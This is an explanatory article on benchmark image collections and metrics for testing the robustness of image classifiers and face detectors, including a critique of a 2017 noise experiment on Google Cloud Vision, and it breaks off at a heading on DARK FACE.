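# Image collections for testing the robustness of image labelling and face detection, and what their results say about deployment

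## What a robustness test on images consists of

A robustness benchmark is a collection of labelled images for testing whether an image-recognition system still gives correct answers when images are degraded or differ in kind from those it was trained on. Some collections contain photographs that an algorithm has altered with noise, blur, simulated fog or heavy compression. Others contain unaltered photographs from a source unlike that of the training images. Researchers use the results to compare models, and people who buy or approve such systems use them to judge whether a system is good enough to deploy.

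### Labelling and face detection

Image labelling, which research papers usually call image classification, means assigning one or more category names to a whole image. Face detection means finding every face in an image and drawing a box around it, without identifying the person. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a review of an annual object recognition competition, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues distinguish classification, which determines whether an image contains any instance of a class, from detection, which determines where the instances are. They consider detection harder because a program can guess a category far more easily than a location.

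Cloud Vision, a Google service that developers send images to over the internet, does both labelling and face detection. According to Google Cloud's *Features list*, a request for labels returns descriptions of the image, each with a confidence score, and a request for faces returns an outline around each face and the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. The service does not do face recognition, the separate task of identifying individuals, which has its own tests. Vendors use different names for the same task, which makes it easy to compare the wrong things. *Losing Confidence in Quality* (Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues, 2019) found that three large cloud providers call labelling "entity detection", "image tagging" and "detect labels".

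### The four parts of a test

Any robustness test needs a set of images, a way of perturbing them, a rule for what counts as a correct answer, and a summary score. A perturbation is any change to an image that leaves its content recognisable to a person. (Where the test uses unaltered photographs from a new source, the choice of source takes the place of the perturbation.)

The rule for a correct answer is difficult to set because "dog", "collie" and "animal" are all true of a photograph of a border collie. When Cummaudo and colleagues sent 5,000 photographs to the labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all three gave the same top label for fewer than 5% of them. Differences in wording probably explain much of this disagreement, because the comparison matched labels as strings of letters and so counted "car" and "automobile" as different answers.

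The tester also has to choose what to compare the system's answer with. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines one measure that compares the answer on the altered image with the true label, and another that compares it with the system's answer on the original image. The second measures only stability, so a system that labels a teapot as a bird in the original image and still does so under heavy noise counts as perfectly stable.

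Summary scores differ in a similar way. *RobustBench* (2020) ranks classifiers on common corruptions by their accuracy on the altered images, averaged over the types and strengths of alteration. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines a network as robust when its performance on altered images is close to its performance on the originals. If noise reduces one classifier's accuracy from 90% to 70% and another's from 60% to 58%, the first is still more accurate on noisy images but has lost more accuracy. A report that calls either one "more robust" needs to state its definition.

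### Scoring a detection

A face detector returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score, and the tester must decide which boxes match a real face. The usual measure of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

If a true box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right, the two share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.67. If the predicted box is also 20 pixels too low, they share 6,400 pixels out of 13,600, and the IoU drops to 0.47. Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, give 0.5 as the typical threshold for a match. At that threshold, the first prediction counts as a match and the second as a false detection.

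Once each box is a hit or a false detection, two ratios follow, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) sets out in their standard form:

- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of the boxes that match a face.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of the faces that some box matches.

Accepting boxes with lower confidence usually finds more faces but also produces more false detections. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall as the confidence cut-off is lowered. AP lies between 0 and 1, though many papers report it as a percentage.

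For example, an image set contains four faces, and a detector returns five boxes. In order of decreasing confidence, they are a hit, a hit, a false detection, a hit and a false detection. Each hit raises recall by 0.25, and precision at the three hits is 1, 1 and 0.75. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.25 × (1 + 1 + 0.75), or about 0.69, and the missed face adds nothing to it.

AP depends on the IoU threshold used to compute it. *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms* lists three versions of AP: one at a threshold of 0.50, a strict one at 0.75, and one averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The same detector can score quite differently on each, so an AP figure is hard to use without its threshold.

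### Corruption, adversarial change and distribution shift

People use the word "robustness" for at least three different things, and evidence about one of them is often weak evidence about the others.

A corruption is a perturbation that a fixed algorithm produces without reference to the system under test. Simulated fog is an example, and it is one of the 15 types in ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built. Tests on corruptions measure the average case. In the notation of Hendrycks and Dietterich, where f is the classifier, x an image, y its true label and c a corruption from a set C, the quantity of interest is

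E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ],

the probability of a right answer, averaged over the corruptions. The average should weight each corruption by roughly how often it occurs in the world. That is a demanding condition, since someone has to know how often fog or sensor noise occurs where the system will run.

An adversarial change is one that somebody has tailored to make a particular system fail. The corresponding quantity is

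min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y ),

the lowest accuracy that any added change δ can cause while its size stays under a budget b. This measures the worst case. Cummaudo and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put markings resembling graffiti on a stop sign, and a neural network read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Good average-case results do not rule out failures like this. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites a proof that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to adversarial change.

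Distribution shift is a difference between the kind of images a model was trained on and the kind it is later used on, and it can occur without anyone altering a photograph. In 2015 the best face detectors reached an average precision (AP) of 97.2% on AFW and 92.1% on PASCAL FACE, two small collections then in wide use. For *WIDER FACE*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2015) collected a more varied set of 32,203 photographs and ran four existing detectors on it without retraining them. None of the four exceeded 75% AP on the easiest portion, and all scored below 30% on the hardest.

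The comparison is a loose one, because the four detectors were not necessarily the record holders on the older sets. The new photographs were also harder in themselves: half of their faces were only 10 to 50 pixels high, against 12% in AFW. Still, a drop of that size is difficult to put down to a change of detectors, and someone who had seen only the AFW score would have expected far too much. (All these detectors are long obsolete.)

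### Noise and Google's Cloud Vision service

In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested labelling and face detection on the same commercial service with the same perturbation. The experiment is small and simple enough to examine in full, and most of the questions it raises also apply to much larger benchmarks.

For labelling they used 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the object each one shows. For face detection they used 40 portraits from a collection named Faces94, 20 from its female category and 20 from its male category. Their main perturbation was impulse noise, also known as salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces some of the values in an image with the darkest or brightest possible value. A colour image stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. If x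 is one of those numbers and p is the noise density, the noisy value is

- 0 with probability p/2,
- x, unchanged, with probability 1 − p,
- 255 with probability p/2.

The formula applies the density to each colour value separately, so the share of pixels affected is higher than the density. If the draws are independent, a density of 14.25% leaves about 37% of pixels with at least one wrong colour value, and 23.8% leaves about 56%. The noise is therefore plainly visible at these levels. Hosseini and colleagues state that people can still easily recognise the contents, and their printed examples support this, but they did not test it on viewers.

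For each image, the researchers recorded the service's answer on the clean version, added noise at a density of 5%, and compared the new answer with the first. They then raised the density five percentage points at a time until the service returned completely different labels or, in the face detection test, no longer found the face. The average density at the stopping point was 14.25% for the ImageNet images and 23.8% for the portraits. By 35%, labelling had failed on all 100 images.

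One of their examples is a photograph of a gazelle. On the clean image the service returned "mammal" with 92% confidence and "gazelle" with 91%, followed by "vertebrate", "wildlife" and several kinds of antelope. At 10% noise it returned "ecosystem", "leaf", "forest" and "flower". They also tried Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to every value, and described the results as similar without giving figures.

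They then passed the noisy images through a noise filter before sending them to the service. For impulse noise they used a weighted average, which estimates a damaged value from its neighbours, and for Gaussian noise a filter that smooths out fine detail. In every case the service gave mostly the same answers on the filtered image as on the original. This seems to be the paper's most useful finding. The noisy images still held enough information for the service to label them properly, and a filtering step that takes little computation restored most of the answers that the noise had changed, without any change to the model.

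The test favoured the filter, though, because the experimenters knew which noise they had added and chose the filter to suit it. A camera in use produces mixtures of noise that aren't known in advance. The experimenters also give no results for clean images passed through the filter, so any harm from leaving it on all the time is unknown.

### What the experiment leaves open

A sample of 100 images is small, and Hosseini and colleagues do not explain how they chose them. Even if they chose the images at random, 100 failures out of 100 at 35% noise would be compatible with a failure rate of about 97% among similar images. The 40 portraits are even weaker evidence, partly because of what Faces94 contains.

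The collection holds portraits of 153 people, 20 of them women, at 180 by 200 pixels. Each person sat at about the same distance from the camera, in front of a plain green background, and spoke while the camera took a sequence of 20 images. The heads hardly turn or tilt. Spacek, who assembled Faces94 and three companion sets for research on face recognition, describes the people in them as mainly first-year students aged 18 to 20, filmed with a camcorder under artificial light, and ranks Faces94 as the easiest of the four. (He also notes that he does not hold signed releases from everyone pictured, which matters to anyone thinking of reusing the images.)

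Since the collection has 20 images of each person, the "first 20 images" of the female category could be one portrait each of 20 women or 20 consecutive frames of the same woman. Hosseini and colleagues do not specify which, so the face detection result could be based on images of as few as two people.

Every portrait also contains exactly one large face. The test could therefore record a missed face but gave the service little opportunity to report a face where there was none. The stopping rule also did not depend on where the service outlined the face, so AP cannot be calculated from these results. The service would probably have missed small, turned or half-hidden faces at lower noise densities, but the experiment included none.

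The choice of score is a larger limitation. A breaking point is the amount of noise at which an answer fails, but an operator usually wants an error rate, the share of images that go wrong at the amount of noise the cameras produce. For labelling, Hosseini and colleagues come close to this by plotting the share of images that had failed by each density. But the noise is random, and they stopped at the first failure, so they recorded an image that failed on one unlucky draw at 10% as breaking at 10%, even if it would have passed on most other draws. This lowers the average breaking point. Testing in steps of five percentage points has the opposite effect, because an image that would have failed at 11% was recorded at 15%.

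Under the lenient labelling rule, an image counts as a failure only when all its labels have changed, so a photograph that loses "gazelle" and keeps "mammal" still passes. The experiment compares the service's labels with its own earlier ones, so it measures how stable they are, not how often they were right to begin with. The two averages do not show that face detection withstands noise better than labelling, because the images, their resolution and the definition of failure differ between the two halves of the experiment.

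It is also unclear which kind of robustness the result concerns. Hosseini and colleagues describe their noisy images as a form of adversarial example, but "simple corruptions" seems a better description because the noise is random and does not depend on the model. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite the work among studies of such corruptions. In a revised version from July 2017, Hosseini and colleagues add that a driverless car may wrongly identify objects in rainy weather. That may well be true, but they tested no images of rain, and salt-and-pepper noise looks nothing like it.

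Finally, the figures describe the service on 7 April 2017, when the experimenters used the demonstration page on Google's website. Google Cloud's *Vision release notes* record an update to the label model on 21 June 2017, a month before the revised paper appeared with the April figures unchanged. Google made another label model the default in December 2020, announced a new face detection model in December 2022, and announced a further label model in August 2024. In February 2020 it also replaced labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person", and a comparison of labels would count this policy change as a change in the answer.

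Updates of this kind do not reliably improve results. In *HAPI*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2022) ran the same data through commercial image, speech and text services at intervals between 2020 and 2022, and found that performance had changed in more than 60% of 63 service-dataset pairs. Google's image labelling got 1% worse on one collection of photographs and 3.7% better on another. Cummaudo and colleagues tested three services over 11 months, and one changed its top label on 16% of the images in one set and 6% in another. The vendors did not tell developers about such changes, so customers may not notice them. The 2017 figures therefore do not show how well Cloud Vision handles noise today.

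Someone could repeat the experiment on the current service with thousands of images, a fixed set of noise levels and a proper error rate. That would give a sound measurement of how one model handles one kind of artificial noise on one collection of photographs. How much could a person responsible for a system in use conclude from it about the mistakes that system will make, given its particular cameras, their locations and the people they photograph?

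## Choosing images for testing labelling

An accuracy figure for image labelling means little unless the reader knows where the test images came from and how they were chosen. ResNet-152, an image classifier widely used by researchers since about 2016, correctly labels 78% of the images in one standard collection, 67% in a second built to resemble the first, 29% in a third and 6% in a fourth. All four collections consist of unaltered photographs.

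### What ImageNet contains

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives ImageNet's size as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, an average of 650 per category. The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. To find candidate images, the ImageNet researchers entered each category's names into several image search engines. They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and added broader terms to get more results, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet".

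Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, then checked whether each candidate image showed the object. An image stayed in the collection only if a convincing majority of the workers who saw it accepted it. The number of votes varied with the category, because people agree more readily on whether an image shows a cat than on whether it shows a Burmese cat.

Most tests use only the part of ImageNet prepared for an annual competition. It has 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, and the list has not changed since 2012. It contains 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per category) and 100,000 test images. The organisers never released the test labels for this version, so researchers test on the validation images, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) does. Most tests with artificial perturbations, including ImageNet-C,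 use altered copies of the same 50,000 photographs.

### Why testers choose it

ImageNet's validation set is large, its labels are public, and it has published scores to compare with. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) counted more than 76,000 citations of the original ImageNet paper by November 2024.

Two scores are comparable only if the testers counted correct answers in the same way. Top-1 accuracy requires the model's highest-ranked label to match the true one, while top-5 accuracy accepts a match anywhere among the five highest. (Accuracy here means top-1 unless stated otherwise.) Models that compare images with text have no built-in list of categories. In zero-shot classification, the tester gives such a model 1,000 category names and the model picks the one that fits the image best. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) scores its models this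 way and also by finding the ten most similar training images and taking their most common category. Zero-shot scores are hard to reproduce without the list of names, because the wording of the names affects the results. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) compares three lists of names for the same 1,000 categories, and notes that many papers report a significant effect from the way testers phrase the text.

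### How many images are enough

Size matters because of sampling error, the part of a result that comes from the luck of which images the test happened to include. If a model's true accuracy is p and the tester draws n images at random, about 95% of test results will fall within

p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

If a model labels 80% of 100 test images correctly, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2) / √100, or about ±8 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 72% to 88%. At the same measured accuracy, the margin falls to ±0.8 points with 10,000 images and ±0.35 points with 50,000.

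Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) report in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that one network scored 82.5% on the 50,000 validation images, with an interval from 82.2% to 82.8%. The same network scored 72.2% on a set of 10,000 images, with a wider interval (71.3% to 73.1%).

The margin of error is far wider for a single category. ImageNet has 50 validation images per category, which gives a margin of about ±11 percentage points at 80% accuracy, so the set gives only a rough measure of how well a model recognises one particular object. An operator who cares mainly about forklifts needs several hundred pictures of them for testing.

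The formula also assumes that the images are a random sample of those the system will label in use. ImageNet photographs are not a random sample of what warehouse cameras record, and adding more of them does not fix that. With 50,000 images, sampling error is close to negligible, and nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the images are representative.

### What comes with ImageNet's photographs

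People who take photographs to share on the web tend to show the subject clearly and from the usual angle. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the labelled object fills 35.8% of the image on average in the ImageNet competition set, compared with 24.1% in the PASCAL VOC collection. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that ImageNet scenes often show a single isolated object. A fixed camera in a shop or on a street rarely produces such pictures.

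The choice of categories is also odd for most practical purposes. Of the 1,000 categories, 120 are dog breeds, which the organisers included to test fine distinctions. Dog breeds therefore account for 12% of the overall score, and confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier lowers a model's score as much as confusing a cat with a candle. Some labels are also wrong, which makes differences between very accurate models less meaningful.

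ImageNet's collection procedure did not include asking the people in the photographs for consent, so the collection is unsuitable for an organisation that needs consent from everyone in its test images. In 2021 the ImageNet project found at least one face in 243,198 of the competition set's 1,431,093 images, about 17%, and released a version with faces blurred. Models trained on the blurred images were only slightly less accurate. Testers should record which version they used.

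### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a much smaller collection, with 60,000 colour images in ten categories: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each image is only 32 by 32 pixels. Its makers took the images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small web pictures, and paid students to label them. They set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 images for testing.

CIFAR-10 lets a research group with little computing power try many ideas quickly before moving to ImageNet, which has about 24 times as many training images and roughly 100 times as many pixels in each. CIFAR-10 is now poor at distinguishing between good models, since the best one had an error rate of only 0.5% by 2021. A low score today is more likely to come from a fault in the training or the test code than from a subtle lack of robustness. Deployed systems usually have to label many more kinds of object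 at much higher resolution, so a high score is weak evidence of how well they will work.

Models lose accuracy even on new images like those in the original test set. Recht and colleagues drew 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the source of CIFAR-10, and labelled them by CIFAR-10's rules. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the weakest model's fell from 85.6% to 73.1%.

### ImageNetV2 and the dispute over its accuracy drop

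The same researchers made ImageNetV2 by repeating the collection of ImageNet's validation set with new images, to test whether years of tuning models against the same 50,000 images had inflated the published scores. They took candidates from Flickr, a photo-sharing site and one of ImageNet's original sources, and kept to a similar range of upload dates. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each candidate showed its category. The share who said it did is the image's selection frequency.

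The researchers mixed original validation images into the same tasks, which let them measure selection frequencies for the old set as well. For each category they then drew ten new images whose frequencies matched the old ones, 10,000 in all. Models typically lost 11 to 14 points on the new set. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. The order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well:

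new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 percentage points.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error rate into three parts. Let S be the old test set and S′ the new one, D and D′ the wider populations of images that they represent, and L the error rate. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

L(D′) − L(S′) is sampling error in the new set, which is about one point at most with 10,000 images. L(S) − L(D) is the effect of tuning on the old images, and L(D) − L(D′) is the effect of a difference between the old and new kinds of image.

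Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.11 points on the new ones. If tuning were the main cause of the drop in accuracy, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because they followed more rounds of tuning. The result is good evidence against the usual form of overfitting, though Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have contributed about equally to every model's drop, which would have left the pattern unchanged.

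"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" concludes that the images in its new test set, ImageNetV2, are slightly harder than the originals. It also shows how much the selection rule matters by comparing three versions drawn from the same pool of candidates, all with labels checked by hand. The versions differ in selection frequency, the share of workers who judged that an image belonged in its category. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points when the frequencies matched those of the original images (average 0.73) and by 3.2 points when every image had a frequency of at least 0.7 (average 0.85). It rose by 2.1 points with the ten most often selected images in each category (average 0.93). The selection rule thus moved the average score by about 14 points, so a report of an ImageNetV2 result needs to name the version.

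Matching the selection frequencies had failed to match the images' difficulty. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in the votes. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true selection frequency. Because ImageNet's images had already passed a quality check and the Flickr candidates had not, a Flickr image with eight votes out of ten is more likely to have scored above its true frequency than an ImageNet image with the same score. Matching on the observed votes therefore lets in Flickr images that are harder than their ImageNet counterparts.

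They illustrate this with a simple model in which the true frequencies follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters (α + 1, β) for ImageNet and (α, β) for Flickr. With n voters per image, the matched set behaves like a mixture that draws a share n / (n + α + β) from the ImageNet curve and the rest from the Flickr curve. If α and β are both 2, the ImageNet share is only 71% with ten voters, rising to 91% with 40.

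The researchers then had 40 new workers judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, a gap that the first round of voting had hidden. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. This account seems convincing, mainly because the new votes showed the gap it predicted. It also supports Recht and colleagues' view that the new images were harder and that overfitting was not the main problem.

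A drop of about 11 points on ImageNetV2 is therefore normal and does not indicate a weak model. By the formula above, a model that scores 80% on the validation set should score about 68.6% on ImageNetV2. A score well below that would deserve investigation, although the formula is based on models from 2018 and earlier, and newer ones may not follow it.

### ObjectNet

Web photographs tend to show objects from flattering angles, so *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) uses newly commissioned pictures. Mechanical Turk workers photographed household objects in their own homes. A phone app gave each worker a randomly chosen room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom), object rotation (one of 50) and camera position (above, at 45 degrees or from the side), so a chair might lie on its back on a bathroom floor.

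The researchers collected 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and discarded about 48% of them. Many workers had photographed a picture on a screen because they did not own the object. The final set has 50,000 images in 313 categories. Only 113 of these categories are also among ImageNet's 1,000, so a test of an ImageNet-trained model uses just the 18,574 images in those categories.

Six models published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet images of the same 113 categories. ResNet-152 scored 29%. In a preliminary test, seven annotators named the objects correctly about 95% of the time. The models' accuracy varied by about 20 points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 points each for room and viewpoint. When Barbu and colleagues counted only the favourable settings, accuracy recovered most of the way to its usual level.

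A low score on ObjectNet therefore suggests that a model depends on objects appearing in their usual position and surroundings. This is useful to know for a home robot or a phone app, but less so for outdoor cameras, since the collection contains no vehicles larger than a bicycle, no animals, and nothing too heavy or dangerous to move. Some errors may also be less serious than they look. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* notes that ObjectNet images contain multiple objects, and naming a neighbouring object is a different mistake from naming one that isn't in the image.

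The licence forbids using the images to adjust any model. Every image also has a one-pixel red border, which makes copies easier to trace in training data. The tester must remove the border before running the test.

### ImageNet-A and selection by a model's failures

ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, got wrong. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019) downloaded images for 200 ImageNet categories from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo and iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each image, and discarded the image if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the correct category more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often any one confusion (such as Persian cat for lynx) could appear, and picked clear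 images by hand. For dragonflies, the filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452, and 80 went into the collection.

On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 was 2.17% accurate, ResNet-152 was 6.1% accurate, and the best model in the study was 28.2% accurate. Ordinary classifiers reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same categories, and the researchers estimate human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The low scores should not be read as the accuracy to expect in use, because the images were heavily filtered. The first filter alone removed almost nine in ten of the dragonfly photographs.

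The selection rule also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose models A and B each mislabel 200 of 1,000 photographs, including 100 that both get wrong, so each is 80% accurate. If a tester keeps only the 200 photographs that A got wrong, A scores 0% and B scores 50%. If the tester keeps only the photographs that B got wrong, the scores are reversed. The difference comes entirely from which model's errors the tester used to select the photographs.

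ImageNet-A contains only images that ResNet-50 mislabelled, which lowers ResNet-50's score and, to some degree, the scores of models that make similar mistakes. DeiT-small, a network with a quite different design, scored 19.0%. Its lead over ResNet-50 is probably partly a real improvement and partly an effect of this filter, and the ImageNet-A score alone can't separate the two. Every other model in the study also did badly, so the failures are not peculiar to ResNet-50.

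The same bias can affect comparisons between models and people. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) used a set of images, half of which had fooled a network called EfficientNet. The paper acknowledges that this may put networks in general at a disadvantage, so it also reports results separately for the half that EfficientNet got right. Anyone who builds a collection of hard cases from their own system's errors would be sensible to do the same. Such a collection is good for finding out what goes wrong, but it should not be used to decide whether to replace the system with a competitor's.

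### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet's workers had instructions to reject drawings and paintings. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected 30,000 images of this kind, including cartoons, origami figures, tattoos, toys and embroideries, covering 200 ImageNet categories. Most came from Flickr searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Mechanical Turk workers filtered the results and graduate students checked them again.

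ResNet-50 mislabelled 63.9% of these images, compared with 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photographs in the same 200 categories. ResNet-152 mislabelled 58.7% and 6.8%. The comparison has to use the same categories because the 200 are easier to tell apart than the full 1,000, on which ResNet-152's error is 21.7%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts the model's answers to the 200 categories on both sets of images to keep the comparison fair.

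ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories with black-and-white drawings. Wang, Ge and colleagues introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each category name and removed irrelevant results by hand. They aimed for 50 images per category and added flipped and rotated copies where they had fewer. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, scored 12.0% on the sketches, compared with 56.5% on the validation photographs.

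A low score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch suggests that a model relies more on colour and surface texture than on shape. This matters much more for a service that labels whatever users upload than for a camera that will never be pointed at a drawing. The two scores are not independent evidence, because ImageNet-R includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch.

A tester who keeps each model's answer for every image, and not just the totals, can detect smaller differences between models. The sketch results show how. Wang and colleagues retrained AlexNet with their own method and counted which images each version got right. Both were right on 5,025 images, only the original on 1,098, and only the retrained version on 1,617. The gain is 519 images, or 1.0 point on a set that *Beyond Heuristic Prompting* (2026) lists at 50,889 images. Since both versions saw the same images, only the images on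 which they differ add uncertainty, and the 95% margin on the gain is roughly 1.96 × √(1,098 + 1,617) / 50,889, or ±0.2 points. Treating the two scores as separate samples would double the margin to ±0.4. The flipped copies in the set make both margins slightly too narrow.

### Scores of current models

Almost all the figures above come from models published between 2012 and 2020, so they are not an upper limit on what models can do now. Many newer models are trained on images and captions from the web, which include plenty of drawings and cluttered rooms. If such a model scores highly on ImageNet-R, that may show only that its training data included similar renditions.

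Researchers still use the collections. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) tests on ImageNet's validation set, ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, and *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the same five and ObjectNet. Because both papers study how to adapt models, they report results for a version of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Their scores therefore don't show how well the strongest models of 2025 and 2026 perform. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* is a better guide to that for ordinary photographs. Of the models it tested without training on ImageNet's categories, SigLIP 2, which Google released in 2025, was the most accurate on the validation set.

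To judge whether a product's score is good by current standards, a buyer would do better to run a recent model on the same images, with the same category names, than to look for a published score. This takes little extra work once the test is set up, and it allows the image-by-image comparison described above.

### Matching the collection to the question

| Question | Collection | Test images | Categories | Compare the score with |
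|---|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model compare with published ones on clear web photographs? | ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,000 | Published scores with the same counting rule |
| Does a new training idea work at all, at low cost? | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | The same model without the new idea |
| Does the validation score hold up on newly collected photographs? | ImageNetV2, matched version | 10,000 | 1,000 | The score that the straight-line formula predicts |
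| Does the model need objects in their usual pose and setting? | ObjectNet | 18,574 in shared categories | 113 shared with ImageNet | ImageNet photographs of the same 113 categories |
| What kinds of natural photograph still cause errors? | ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | Human accuracy, and other models only with caution |
| Can the model label cartoons, toys and artwork? | ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | ImageNet photographs of the same 200 categories |
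| Can it recognise shapes without colour or texture? | ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 1,000 | The validation score |
| How often will it be wrong on one organisation's own cameras? | None of these | – | – | A deployment sample |

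## Choosing images for testing face detection

A face detection test needs photographs with a box drawn around every face. Drawing boxes takes longer than choosing labels, and many collections of face photographs don't have them. WIDER FACE does, and researchers have relied on it heavily since 2015. *Weave Mamba Fusion* (2026), which presents a new lightweight detector, still uses WIDER FACE to train the detector and compare it with others. Testers also borrow collections built for other purposes, such as estimating age, but doing so involves a trade-off.

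### WIDER FACE and its three tiers

WIDER FACE contains 32,203 photographs with 393,703 faces marked by boxes, about 12 per photograph. Yang and colleagues began with a list of events, such as parades, press conferences and picnics, and collected 1,000 to 3,000 images of each from search engines such as Google and Bing. They then removed near-duplicates and images without a face. One annotator drew each box tightly around the forehead, chin and cheeks, and two others checked it. The annotators also recorded how much of each face was hidden and whether its pose was unusual. They flagged faces of about 10 pixels or less that were very hard to recognise, so that tests could ignore them.

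Searching for events produced crowds, odd angles and half-hidden faces, which portrait collections lack, but it also means that every photograph contains at least one face. Average precision (AP) accounts for false faces that a detector reports in the background of these photographs, but the collection can't show how often a camera would raise a false alarm while watching an empty corridor all night.

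For each event, the researchers randomly assigned 40% of the images to training, 10% to validation and 50% to testing. *LIMO* (2025) reports 12,880, 3,226 and 16,097 images respectively, in 61 event categories, though the original paper counts 60. Yang and colleagues kept the boxes for the test images private and score predictions that people send them. Anyone who wants an immediate score must use the validation images, as *Weave Mamba Fusion* does. Validation scores deserve slightly less trust because developers have the boxes for those images and can tune their detectors on them.

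Because WIDER FACE is split at random, its training and test images come from the same searches. There is almost no distribution shift when a detector trained on WIDER FACE is also tested on it, so a high score shows that the detector has learned this kind of photograph well.

Papers usually report three scores, for an easy, a medium and a hard tier. To set the tiers, Yang and colleagues used EdgeBox, an older program that proposes boxes likely to contain an object of any kind. With 8,000 proposals per image, its average recall on faces was 92% for the easy tier, 76% for the medium tier and 34% for the hard tier. They also ranked the events by recall and split them into three groups of 20. When they ranked the events by face size, traffic, festivals and parades were the hardest, and tennis, spas and surgeons were among the easiest.

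EdgeBox had the most trouble with small faces. It detected more than 90% of faces over 50 pixels high, but fewer than 30% of those between 10 and 50 pixels. Its recall also fell from 77% for unobstructed faces to 37% for heavily obstructed ones, and from 78% for typical poses to 34% for atypical ones. The hard tier is therefore largely a test of small faces, and an operator whose cameras photograph people at a service counter can reasonably give more weight to the easy tier.

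Since EdgeBox is not a face detector, the tiers are not built around one detector's mistakes, as ImageNet-A is around ResNet-50's. But they reflect what was difficult for a general-purpose program in 2015, and a modern detector may have trouble with other things.

FDDB, an older collection, is now mainly of historical interest. It has 5,171 faces in 2,845 images from the Yahoo! news website, so it leans towards celebrities, and only 8% of its faces are under 50 pixels high. *InfantFace* (2026), a study of face detection in newborn babies, ran three general-purpose detectors on FDDB. Each had an AP of 0.99 or 1.00 at an intersection over union (IoU) threshold of 0.5, so FDDB can't help anyone choose between them.

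### DARK FACE and the effect of the images on the score

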